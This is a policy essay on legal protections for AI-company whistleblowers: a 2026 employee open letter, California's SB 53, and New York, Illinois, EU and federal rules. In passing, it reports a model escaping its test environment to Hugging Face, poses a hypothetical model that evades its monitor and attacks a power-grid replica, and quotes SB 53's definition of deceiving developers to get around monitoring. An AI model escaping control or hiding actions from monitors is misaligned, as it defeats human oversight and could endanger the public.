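On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that capabilities might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) points out that they did not ask any company to slow down yet.

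By that evening 1,134 people had signed, 867 of them by name, according to a saved copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026). Two years earlier, all four signatories of the right-to-warn letter who still worked at OpenAI had signed anonymously. Speaking openly had become easier, at least on this subject.

It was also much safer, because Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, and nobody had to criticise an employer or reveal a secret. Even so, only about 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's signed, according to a rough count that Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Many of the others may have disagreed with the statement or never seen it.

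Outsiders learned from the statement what well-informed people believed, which is useful evidence, but not what those people had seen. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in a week earlier, and the public learned the details from the two companies. Nobody could have worked them out from the statement. An official who read it would have known that many researchers were worried, but not which model to examine or which document to request.

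Collective statements also tend to become vaguer as more people sign them. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that AI could cause human extinction, complained that the phrase "address emerging risks" could refer either to models breaking out of tests or to AI replacing humanity. Mowshowitz thinks the ambiguity was deliberate and worth it because it allowed people with different views of the danger to sign. He is probably right about petitions, but a warning about a particular model needs to be specific.

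Open letters therefore cannot replace individual disclosures, but they may make them easier. An employee who sees her company's chief scientist sign a public statement about danger has less reason to fear that colleagues will shun her for raising a concern. Social pressure deterred about half or more of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied. A group could also go further than the 2026 signatories without leaking anything. If 40 members of a safety team publicly asked their company to show a named report to an outside evaluator, the evaluator would know where to look, and the company could not easily single out one of them.

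The signatories were heard, but their influence is hard to separate from that of the Hugging Face incident. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI laws called the models' behaviour a "warning shot" and urged the companies to coordinate the pace of development. The incident affected OpenAI more directly. Sam Altman said it had forced the company to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

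### False alarms and the people who judge them

Any office that invites warnings will receive many useless ones. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in 2025, roughly 12,000 of them from two people. Beri and Baker cite critics who consider its team of 30 to 50 tip readers far too small. An office for AI employees would have fewer potential sources, but its tips would be harder to assess. A financial regulator can compare a company's accounts with its bank records, but there is no equally settled way to show that a model is dangerous.

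Beri and Baker argue that the number of false tips matters less than how often they lead to punishment. If officials often punish companies over false tips, a company gains less by obeying the rules, because it may be punished anyway.

Much depends on how well the people reading the tips can judge them. When real dangers are rare, even fairly competent officials will mostly act on mistaken warnings. To take invented numbers, suppose an office receives 100 technical warnings in a year, two of which describe a real danger. Its staff recognise nine out of ten real dangers, but also believe one in ten of the mistaken warnings. On average they will act on 1.8 real dangers and 9.8 false ones, so about 85 per cent of their interventions will be mistakes. If better experts reduce the share of mistaken warnings they believe to one in a hundred, that figure falls to about 35 per cent.

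LawAI proposes sending whistleblowers' reports to a designated office that already handles sensitive information about AI, and suggests the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. This would help with both secrecy and expertise. But even experts may not reach a clear answer, as METR and Anthropic's own researchers found with the evidence on Anthropic's acceleration.

Officials can act before settling such questions. They could first check that the test report an employee describes exists, then ask the company to explain it, then have an outside evaluator repeat the test. Each step does little harm if the warning turns out to be wrong, and only the last requires much technical skill. The office would need the legal power to demand documents, or the company could end the inquiry by declining to answer. It would also need to move quickly, since a model may be obsolete before a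 slow investigation finishes.

Other evidence could help officials check some warnings. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats whistleblower programmes as one of six ways to find out whether a country or company is following rules on large-scale AI. Such programmes are simple and ready to use, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Baker and colleagues would combine them with technical methods, such as power meters and devices that record the data passing between AI chips. If an employee reported a secret training run, those records could support or contradict her report. Much of this equipment does not exist yet, and it would be less useful for checking a report that a model had hidden its mistakes from its testers.

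## What California's SB 53 protects

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, protects some employees of AI companies who report a catastrophic danger, even if nobody has broken a law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The state's older whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, covers reports of lawbreaking, so it did not protect the engineer in San Francisco whose model could attack a power grid. SB 53 might protect her, depending on her job and how much of the attack a human would direct.

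### From SB 1047 to SB 53

State senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 53 and its predecessor, SB 1047. The earlier bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against disasters, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down. According to Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Proposed California AI Bill Contains Whistleblower Provisions*, it would also have forbidden developers and their contractors to stop employees from telling the state's attorney general or Labor Commissioner about a risk of critical harm, or to punish them for doing so.

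Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest models, which might give the public a false sense of security, and that it applied strict standards even to their most basic uses. *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September analysis of the later bill, quotes his veto message at length, and none of the objections in it concerns whistleblowers.

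Senator Scott Wiener's second attempt was at first mainly a whistleblower bill. In April 2025, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* (2025), it protected people who reported "critical risks" from AI models, required a way to report them anonymously and planned a public computing cluster. On 9 July, Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced that the largest companies would also have to publish information about safety.

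The whistleblower terms were broadest that month. Readers can compare them with the final law using the same Assembly committee's July analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025).

| | July 2025 version | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Who could report a danger | All employees, plus outside firms working on catastrophic risk and their staff | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |
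| What they could report | A catastrophic risk | A specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk |
| People killed or seriously injured | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| How the harm arises | One incident, scheme or course of conduct | One incident |
| Cyberattacks | Any that the model conducts or assists | Only those without meaningful human oversight |

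The lower casualty threshold made the final law broader. All the other changes in the table made it narrower.

Most of the narrowing came in amendments dated 5 September. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the removal of contractors among the changes made to satisfy opponents, and notes that this cost auditors and red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses, their protection. The same round of changes dropped independent audits and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weaker whistleblower terms to bargaining between Wiener and the industry in the final weeks.

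Legislators had little time to examine the result. The Assembly sent the bill back to the committee because it had changed so much since July. At the hearing on 11 September, each side could call two witnesses, who had two minutes each (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2025).

### Covered employees and everyone else

SB 53 added sections 1107 to 1107.2 to the Labor Code. These sections bind frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The text is available in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from the law archive AGORA.

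It isn't obvious which companies the law covers. In January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* could identify only OpenAI and xAI from public information. Three days later, *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a METR guide for AI company staff, also named Google and Anthropic among the developers governed by Californian and European rules. Companies seldom publish how much computing power they use, so an employee outside the training team may not know whether the law applies to her employer.

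Only a covered employee may report a danger that involves no violation. SB 53 defines this as an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this causes death, injury or loss of property.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm.
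- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

A member of a team that tests models for dangerous behaviour is almost certainly covered. LawAI finds it unclear who else is. Security staff might qualify because they guard the model weights, and then a large share of a company's workforce could be covered. Or a court could limit coverage to the few people who handle catastrophic risks. LawAI thinks the law's wording is broad enough to include most employees whose work relates to AI safety.

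In practice, the company is the first to decide which employees are covered. It must either display a notice of these rights in the workplace or send one to every covered employee each year and obtain an acknowledgement. The lawyers Gray and Noveroske advise companies to identify their covered employees and notify them. An employee who receives no notice could reasonably assume that she has no protection, although her employer's list doesn't bind a court. A notice displayed in the workplace would reach everyone, but it might not tell an employee whether she is covered.

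SB 53's whistleblower protections do not cover contractors unless a court treats them as employees. LawAI thinks a court might do so for someone who works full time for one company on a long contract. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, a law firm's advice to employers, points to California's broad definitions of employment and suggests that developers make sure their contractors comply too. The new sections do not mention former employees, so it is unclear how much they protect someone who speaks up after leaving.

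SB 53 also indirectly protects other employees. Section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports a violation of law, and SB 53 gave AI companies new legal duties. Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and they must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. In 2024 a company could break its own safety policy without breaking any law. Section 1102.5 now protects an accountant or designer at a large developer who reports such a breach to the government.

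This protection depends on what the company promises in its framework. The state sets no minimum standard for these promises, so if a company promises little, most of its staff will have few breaches to report.

### What counts as a catastrophic danger

The Labor Code now defines a catastrophic risk as "a foreseeable and material risk" of a disaster to which a company's "development, storage, use, or deployment of a foundation model" would "materially contribute". A foundation model is a general-purpose model trained on a broad set of data. The disaster must involve either "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people" or, failing that, property damage or losses of more than $1 billion. It must also arise from "a single incident" in which the model is doing one of three things:

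- Giving "expert-level assistance" to someone who is making or releasing a nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapon.
- Acting with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", where the act is a cyberattack or, had a person done it, would be murder, assault, extortion or theft.
- "Evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

The definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government, information that people could get in similar form elsewhere, and harm caused by a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in share value does not count as property damage.

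Sections 1107 to 1107.2 refer to foundation models, whereas the law's transparency rules refer to frontier models, which are foundation models above the computing threshold. A covered employee can therefore report a danger from a model below the threshold, as long as her employer has trained or begun training one above it.

The San Francisco engineer's finding might not qualify. If a human hacker would direct the attack on the power grid, the attack falls outside the definition no matter how many people it might kill. If the model would carry out the attack alone after one instruction, she could argue that there would be no meaningful oversight. Under the July wording, it would not have mattered who directed the attack.

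The single-incident limit excludes other large harms. LawAI doubts, for example, that an employee could report a model as a catastrophic risk if it threatened hundreds of people through different channels and at different times.

The company's activities must also pose a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" as a result of the catastrophic risk. A model that could steal $2 billion from banks without human help would meet the definition of a catastrophic risk, but a court might find that it endangers people's money and not their health or safety. Showing that a danger is "specific" may be harder. If California's courts follow the federal tribunals, they will ask how likely the harm is and when it may occur. The safety team in *AI 2027* might have struggled to answer because it had only circumstantial evidence against Agent-4.

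### Where a report can go, and how sure the employee must be

A covered employee can report a danger to the attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her at the company, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. SB 53 does not specify which attorney general it means (Luskin, 2025, *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*), but it must mean California's, because it gives the attorney general duties towards the state's legislature. An employee can also report to the United States attorney general, who is a federal authority. It is less clear whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority, and Luskin and LawAI both leave the question open.

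The Office of Emergency Services is not on the list, although it receives the companies' incident reports and summaries of the risks from their internal models. A covered employee who warns the office of a danger has no protection under the new sections, but if she reports a violation to it, section 1102.5 protects her because the office is a government agency. No provision of SB 53 protects a disclosure to the press.

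Covered employees may also use the attorney general's whistleblower hotline. LawAI criticises the external channels for not guaranteeing confidentiality, though officials must keep a hotline caller's identity confidential during their initial review. Reports from covered employees are exempt from public-records requests. The attorney general may pass them to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government, but must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security.

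The employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that her information reveals the danger or a violation. This is a common standard, which section 1102.5 already used, although Luskin argues that it departs from standard whistleblower law by requiring her to show more than a good-faith belief. She has to prove only that she had good grounds to think at least 51 people would be hurt, not that they would be. The disaster she must have in mind is unusually large and precisely defined, which could still discourage her from reporting. LawAI expects that it will, because the risks of AI are new and hard to calculate.

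### What an employee can win in court

A covered employee can sue over retaliation herself, as National Law Review explains, but only the attorney general can seek penalties for violations of the law's transparency rules. She must first show that her report probably contributed to the punishment. The burden of proof then shifts to the company, as it does under section 1102.5.

An employee can also ask for an injunction before trial, for example to stop the company from dismissing her. The court must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company violated the law. When deciding on a temporary order, it must also consider whether the retaliation would frighten other covered employees. The order stays in force if the company appeals. John Barnett's aviation case took years, so an early injunction may be the most useful remedy in the law. It could keep an employee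 in her job while the model she is worried about is still in use.

Temporary relief does not stop a company from disciplining or dismissing a whistleblower for unrelated conduct. Her protection may therefore depend largely on whether a court believes the company's stated reason. OpenAI, for example, alleged mishandling of sensitive information when it dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026.

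Lawyers disagree about what whistleblowers can win under SB 53. Regulatory Oversight's *California charts the frontier with first law setting reporting and compliance requirements* (2025) says they can win only injunctions and legal fees, but Greenberg Traurig and LawAI think they can also win damages. Sections 1107 to 1107.2 mention injunctions and fees but not damages, back pay or reinstatement, and they preserve remedies available under other laws. An employee who reported a violation can therefore also sue under section 1102.5. The uncertainty is greatest for an employee who reported a danger but no violation. Luskin suggests that such an employee might do better to rely on California's older common-law claim for a dismissal that violates public policy.

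A large developer that lies about catastrophic risk faces a penalty of up to $1 million, but that penalty does not apply to retaliation. LawAI puts the state penalty for retaliation, under an older law, at no more than $10,000 per violation, which is 0.002 per cent of a year's revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million. A lawsuit and the publicity around it are more likely to deter such a company than the fine.

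### The anonymous process inside large companies

Large frontier developers must give covered employees a "reasonable internal process" for anonymously reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of the transparency rules. Each month, the company must update the person who made the report on its investigation and what it has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any officer or director accused of wrongdoing in a report.

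This makes it harder for managers to keep a warning from the board. OpenAI's published policy sets no general deadline for handling safety concerns, so the monthly update also helps with the most serious ones. But the directors might first hear of a warning three months after the employee sent it, which is a long time at the current pace of AI progress.

LawAI warns that companies may be able to work out who sent a report, particularly if only a small group can use the reporting process. SB 53 does not forbid them from trying. The process must be "reasonable", which also leaves companies a lot of freedom. A company could have its own lawyers run the process, though their duty is to the company, or choose an executive whose decisions employees may want to question.

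SB 53 also sets a lower standard for using the anonymous reporting process than for being protected from retaliation. An employee may submit a report in good faith, but if the company identifies her and retaliates, she is protected only if she also had reasonable cause for her belief. Someone with an honest but poorly supported worry can therefore use the process as intended and still lose her job. The legislature could easily have used the good-faith standard for both, at least for reports that never leave the company.

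### Two employees who see the same result

Suppose a large frontier developer in San Francisco is testing an unreleased model. In one test, the model leaves the computers it is supposed to stay on, hides this from the program monitoring it and breaks into a replica of a power grid's control system. No person directs the attack. Two employees see the result on an internal page. One is a safety researcher whose job is to assess such dangers, and the other is a product engineer who builds the company's phone app. Their managers keep using the model for the company's own research, and both employees think this could end in a disaster.

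The safety researcher is a covered employee. The result involves an autonomous cyberattack and a model evading its developer's control, and the failure of a real grid could easily injure more than 50 people. She can report the result to the attorney general, a federal authority, her manager or the covered colleague responsible for handling the problem, or use the anonymous process. The company may not retaliate or enforce a non-disclosure agreement to stop her. The new sections expressly cover contracts, which settles LawAI's doubt about whether the bill would apply to an agreement with a single employee.

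The product engineer has the same evidence but much less protection. If the test was designed to provoke this behaviour, the behaviour was not a critical safety incident, so the company had no duty to report it as one. Unless the company has broken some other rule, she has no violation to report. Neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 would then protect her if the company dismissed her for writing to the attorney general, or even for telling her own manager. Her safest course is probably to make sure the researcher has seen the result and let the researcher report it.

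The engineer is in a better position if the model did the same thing to a real system during ordinary work. The company then probably has a critical safety incident, which it must report within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If the 15-day limit applies, she has no violation to report until it passes. After that, if she has reasonable cause to believe that the company hasn't reported the incident, section 1102.5 protects her when she tells a government agency about that failure, which would also reveal the incident itself.

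An employee may not know whether her company has reported a problem, because such reports are confidential. LawAI thinks this gives a company a reason to tell its staff when it has made a report, so that they don't contact the authorities needlessly.

She could also have something to report if the company announced that none of its models had ever escaped its control, or if its published framework promised to stop using a model after a result like this one.

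| Situation | Safety researcher | Product engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Test designed to provoke the behaviour, no rule broken | Protected if she reports to the attorney general, a federal authority or the right people at the company | Not protected |
| Incident during ordinary work, not reported within 15 days | Protected | Protected if she reports the violation to a government agency or the right people at the company |
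| False public statement, or breach of the company's framework | Protected | Protected in the same way |
| Either employee gives the result to a newspaper | Not protected | Not protected |

Even in the second and third situations, the engineer takes a greater risk than the researcher. The company may argue that the test result falls under section 1102.5's exception for trade secrets, and the new section that protects the researcher has no such exception.

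The researcher could also lose her protection if the federal government were using the model, because SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a federal contract. A defence contract with strict secrecy rules, like the one in *AI 2027*, might therefore prevent even a covered employee from relying on the law.

### The case for a narrow law and the case against it

The main argument for excluding the engineer is that she may not understand what she has seen. LawAI, which otherwise criticizes the definition, accepts that the people responsible for critical incidents are probably best placed to assess them, so their reports should be better informed. That would help an attorney general with few AI experts. But officials can consider an employee's expertise when they read her report, so the law doesn't need to let her employer dismiss her for sending it.

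Three trade groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, opposed special whistleblower rules for AI. In a joint letter quoted by the Assembly committee, they argued that the state already had robust protections and that separate rules for one industry would cause confusion. They said existing law set a clear line because it depended on whether something was illegal. They considered the phrase "specific and substantial danger" inherently subjective, since people in research may disagree a great deal about what is risky.

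They were right that the standard is vague, but wrong about how much existing law covered. They cited the Sarbanes-Oxley Act as protecting reports of dangers to public health or safety, but it deals with fraud and securities violations. They also cited a state law on unsafe working conditions, which would be of little use to an employee reporting a dangerous model. The amendments did not give companies the clear line they wanted either, because nobody can be certain which employees are covered.

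The amendments may also have made Newsom more likely to sign the bill, since he had vetoed a more ambitious one a year earlier. Even a narrow law protects more people than a failed bill. Anthropic supported SB 53 and described its whistleblower protections as clear. But the Senate had passed an earlier version by 37 votes to none, and the broader July version had unanimous support in two Assembly committees. In a letter that discussed the amendments of 5 September, the trade groups still opposed the bill unless the legislature changed it further. Nobody outside the negotiations can tell whether Newsom would have signed a bill that protected contractors.

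Critics most regret that the final law doesn't cover outsiders. The governor's expert panel had recommended covering all employees, contractors and third parties, according to the San Francisco Public Press, which published Winshell's article. The newspaper estimates that the final wording excludes thousands of junior and mid-level staff, as well as freelancers, temporary workers, outside partners and board members. The number of excluded employees depends on how courts read "covered employee", but outside evaluators are excluded on any reading. Ganz and Koch point out in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that a company can use a non-disclosure agreement to stop an evaluator from reporting a danger to a regulator, or even to the company's own board. Excluding evaluators seems the least defensible of the late changes, because they have the expertise that is supposed to justify a narrow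 law and don't depend on the company for a career or shares.

Ganz and Koch also object that the law puts the heaviest responsibility on the wrong people. A company that releases a model must summarise its risk assessments, but if it later discovers a new danger, it need not report the details until harm has occurred, unless a model deceives it. Any earlier warning is left to an employee who may lose her livelihood. The gap is smaller for internal models, because large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from using them, normally every three months. These summaries could help officials check an employee's warning about an unreleased model.

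Ganz and Koch hope the office will specify what the assessments must contain, so that the companies themselves disclose the dangers. The law's text only weakly supports this hope. It requires the office to set up a way to receive the summaries, but it lets each company propose its own schedule and does not clearly allow the office to dictate the contents.

It is also unclear what officials could do with a good report. LawAI finds that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, and that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken the law. In the example of the two employees, the safety researcher could report the deliberate test to the attorney general with full legal protection, and the company could still be free to carry on.

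### The first year

SB 53 has produced little public evidence about whistleblowing so far. Starting 1 January 2027, the attorney general must publish anonymized yearly totals of the reports received from covered employees. There is no publicly known court decision on the new sections or official guidance on who counts as a covered employee. Because the reports are confidential, the lack of public evidence could mean that employees have given no warnings or that officials are investigating several.

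The main study of SB 53's first year, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, November 2026), concentrates on parts of the law other than its whistleblower protections. It describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies check the companies' claims. During that year, models were documented finding unknown software flaws and getting into outside databases without permission, dangers that had previously been hypothetical.

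Singer and colleagues conclude that California still has to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models, prepare for AI that fully automates AI research, and make sure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The last need bears directly on whistleblowers, because most categories of critical safety incident require death, injury, property loss or a realised catastrophe, so a company may not have to report an alarming near miss. Until the state widens that duty, it will depend on covered employees to learn about many near misses.

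The state has begun to gain some AI expertise. Ganz and Koch reported in 2025 that the attorney general's office was hiring an AI expert, and a co-writer of the Carnegie study has since joined the Office of Emergency Services. Two other contributors have moved to Anthropic and OpenAI, so the state is competing with the companies it oversees for these people.

### SB 53 and the four principles

The right-to-warn letter's first request was that companies not forbid criticism about risk or punish it through vested equity. SB 53 does little about either. It invalidates a contract only to the extent that the contract blocks a protected report, so a company may still require employees never to criticise it in public. The new sections don't define retaliation, and they mention equity only to exclude a fall in its value from property damage. A court would probably find retaliation if a company cancelled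 a covered employee's shares because she made a protected report, but the case would be less clear if the company excluded her from a share sale after she left.

SB 53 comes closest to meeting the second principle, an anonymous reporting process. Large developers must have one, and its reports must reach the directors. But the law doesn't require that employees be able to verify the process's anonymity. It also doesn't send reports to a regulator at the same time or create an independent body of experts to receive them. Employees without safety responsibilities have no guaranteed access, and the law doesn't mention former employees, whom the signatories wanted included.

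SB 53 does not give employees the right, set out in the third principle, to raise concerns with the public as long as they protect trade secrets. It does require companies to publish frameworks and risk summaries, which employees and outsiders can cite without revealing anything confidential.

The fourth principle would protect employees who publish confidential information after other processes have failed, but SB 53 does not protect them, even if the danger is imminent and the attorney general has done nothing. The safety researcher could report the escaped model to everyone on the law's list, hear nothing for months and still have no protection if she told a journalist.

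## New York, Illinois, the European Union and Congress

The product engineer who could not use SB 53 to report a dangerous model in California would have better protection in New York, where the whistleblower law covers employees in any job. Congress has considered a similar national rule but has not passed one. European law goes further in one respect, because it sometimes protects people who take a warning to the press.

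The table compares New York's law, the European Union's directive and the main federal bill, S. 1792, on the five questions for any whistleblower law.

| | New York Labor Law, section 740 | EU Whistleblower Directive, applied to AI | S. 1792 (not enacted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected? | Current and former employees, and individual contractors | Almost anyone who learned of the problem through work, including contractors, job applicants and shareholders | Current and former employees and contractors |
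| What may they report? | Violations of law, and substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety | Infringements of the EU's AI Act | Violations of federal law involving AI, failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger, and security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI |
| To whom? | Supervisors and public bodies | The employer, the authorities and, in some cases, the public | Managers, regulators, law enforcement and Congress |
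| How sure must they be? | Reasonable belief | Reasonable grounds to believe the information is true | Reasonable belief |
| What can they recover? | Their job, lost pay and legal fees, plus punitive damages for wilful retaliation | Full compensation under national law, with temporary relief during the case | Their job, double back pay with interest, damages and legal costs |

### New York

New York's frontier model law, the RAISE Act, appears to add no employee protections of its own. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the Future of Privacy Forum's June 2026 comparison of state and federal proposals, lists whistleblower protections as a common feature of the California, New York and Illinois laws. But its detailed comparison of those protections names only California's and Illinois's.

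New York had less need for new whistleblower protections because Section 740 of its Labor Law already protects employees who report a danger that breaks no rule. The section uses the federal phrase "substantial and specific danger" and has no equivalent of SB 53's threshold of more than 50 casualties or its list of causes. An employee could therefore report a model that endangers 20 people, or one that would help a human hacker attack a power grid.

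Before going to a public body, though, she must make a good-faith effort to tell her supervisor, which means identifying herself, and give the company a reasonable chance to correct the problem. She can skip this step if the danger is imminent and serious, if she reasonably expects someone to destroy evidence, or if she reasonably believes the supervisor already knows and will do nothing.

The RAISE Act still helps indirectly, because it creates new legal duties and section 740 protects anyone who reports a breach of them. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. An employee who knows her company has not reported an incident therefore has a violation to report much sooner in New York.

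New York law protects reports to the authorities well but falls short of the right-to-warn letter's other demands. Section 740 does not require an anonymous reporting process, protect disclosures to the press, or stop companies from forbidding public criticism. It also mainly helps people who work in New York, not those at the companies' California headquarters.

### Illinois

The Illinois legislature passed a frontier AI bill, SB 315, in 2026. *Regulating the Frontier*, an October 2026 report from the think tank AEI, counts it among the three state laws now enacted. The Future of Privacy Forum describes its whistleblower protections as similar to SB 53's. Companies may not retaliate, and they must tell covered employees about their rights and give them a reasonable internal process for anonymous reports.

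SB 315 also requires large frontier developers to undergo independent audits, a requirement that California's legislators removed from SB 53. An employee who is reluctant to contact the government could answer an auditor's questions instead, and the auditor could ask to see the test results she mentions.

Employees outside the safety teams can turn to Illinois's general Whistleblower Act. Since January 2025 it has also protected people who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, if they believe in good faith that the danger exists. Illinois is therefore an exception, like New York, among states that mostly protect only reports of illegal conduct, though Sayidali and colleagues name only New York.

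Illinois meets part of the letter's second principle with its anonymous process, and it gives employees a broad right to report danger to the authorities. Like New York, it does not protect employees who go to a newspaper.

### The European Union

Article 87 of the EU's AI Act applies the Whistleblower Directive, a general law from 2019, to anyone who reports an infringement of the Act. The protection was to begin on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing parts of the AI Act, mainly the rules for high-risk uses of AI, but not this protection.

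The Commission's AI Office, which supervises the most capable general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool that same month. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, call it the world's first whistleblowing channel specialised in AI. Whistleblowers can submit reports and answer follow-up questions anonymously. For the first eight months, however, Article 87 did not protect people who used the tool to report a breach of the AI Act if their employer identified them. They might still have been protected if the same facts breached another EU law, such as one on product safety.

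The directive protects only reports of infringements, so it has the same gap as California's older law, but the gap is smaller in practice because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms from those models. A company that ignores an alarming test result may be breaking that rule. It is less clear whether the rule covers a model that the company uses only internally and has never put on the European market, which is the case that most worries the short-timeline forecasters.

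Europe comes closest to the letter's fourth principle. The letter's signatories left open how long an employee must wait before the official process has failed. Under the directive, a whistleblower may go public if an earlier report to the authorities led to no appropriate action within three months, or six in justified cases. She need not wait if she reasonably believes that the danger to the public is imminent or manifest, or that the authorities are unlikely to deal with the breach. A confidentiality agreement cannot be used against her if she had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach, even if it included trade secrets.

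Once a whistleblower shows that she made a report and then suffered harm, the employer has to prove that it acted for other reasons. In California, she would also have to show that her report contributed to the harm.

The directive's main limit is geographical. An engineer in San Francisco can send a report to the AI Office, but European employment law probably wouldn't stop her American employer from dismissing her. The directive is most useful to staff in the companies' European offices, who may know less about the newest internal models.

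### What S. 1792 would let people report

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) would be the first federal law written for AI whistleblowers. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats, and the Senate referred it to its committee on health, education, labour and pensions. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, sponsored the matching House bill, according to Senator Chris Coons' office (*Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). Grassley's office said that 22 groups wrote to the committee in June to support the Senate bill.

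The bill protects two categories of report. The first covers an "AI security vulnerability", a security lapse that could let someone acquire advanced AI technology "by theft or other means". The technology must be at least roughly as capable as the best available at the time. For example, an employee could report that her company keeps the weights of its newest model on a poorly guarded server, without having to show that a theft would endanger anyone. The category might not apply if a model broke out of its test environment by itself, as OpenAI's did before it reached Hugging Face, because no person would have acquired the model.

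The second category, an "AI violation", covers any violation of federal law related to the development, deployment or use of AI. It also covers "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

Unlike SB 53, S. 1792 has no threshold for casualties, computing power or revenue. It covers any business that pays someone to work, and it defines AI broadly enough to include most software that learns from data. A bank clerk could use it to report that an AI system was breaking federal lending law. This breadth avoids disputes about who counts as a covered employee or which companies are frontier developers. It would also bring in many ordinary workplace complaints unrelated to dangerous models, which the Labor Department would have to process alongside the rare urgent one.

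Gitau and colleagues want to remove the words "failure to appropriately respond", which they say have no precedent in federal whistleblower law. They argue that an employee would have to show both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate, and that a company could cite any response, even a cosmetic one, as a defence. This somewhat overstates the employee's burden. The bill protects a report about conduct that she "reasonably believes" is an AI violation, so she could be wrong about both points and still be protected.

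The wording causes a more basic problem for the first report. Suppose a tester finds that a model will help people design a dangerous virus, and she tells her manager the same day. The company has had no chance to respond, so it has not yet failed to do so. Read literally, the bill might not protect her that day, though it would a month later if the company had done nothing. A court might well read it more generously, since Congress clearly wanted people to report internally, but the tester cannot count on that.

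Companies could defend the wording by pointing out that testers look for dangers every day, and that a company that promptly fixes what they find has done what the public would want. Companies might reasonably object if testers could take each finding straight to Congress. But a report about a danger that the company has already fixed does little harm, because the company can show officials the fix. The civil servants' law has also used the simpler phrase for decades without this extra condition.

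The bill requires a whistleblower's belief to be reasonable as well as sincere, though Luskin writes in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that good faith is enough. Luskin would like the bill to cover breaches of a company's own safety rules, such as OpenAI's reportedly rushed testing of GPT-4 Omni in 2024. Gitau and colleagues propose adding violations of state AI laws, which would partly achieve this because California's SB 53 now requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. As written, the bill covers a breach of SB 53 only if the company also broke a federal law or failed to respond to a danger.

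### Where a report could go

Under S. 1792, an employee could take her concern to a supervisor, someone at the company with the authority to deal with it, the attorney general, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, or any member of Congress. SB 53 leaves open whether reports to Congress are protected, and S. 1792 settles that by naming Congress. It also lets an employee choose an official who she thinks will understand the matter, which could help because many AI employees doubt that the government would act.

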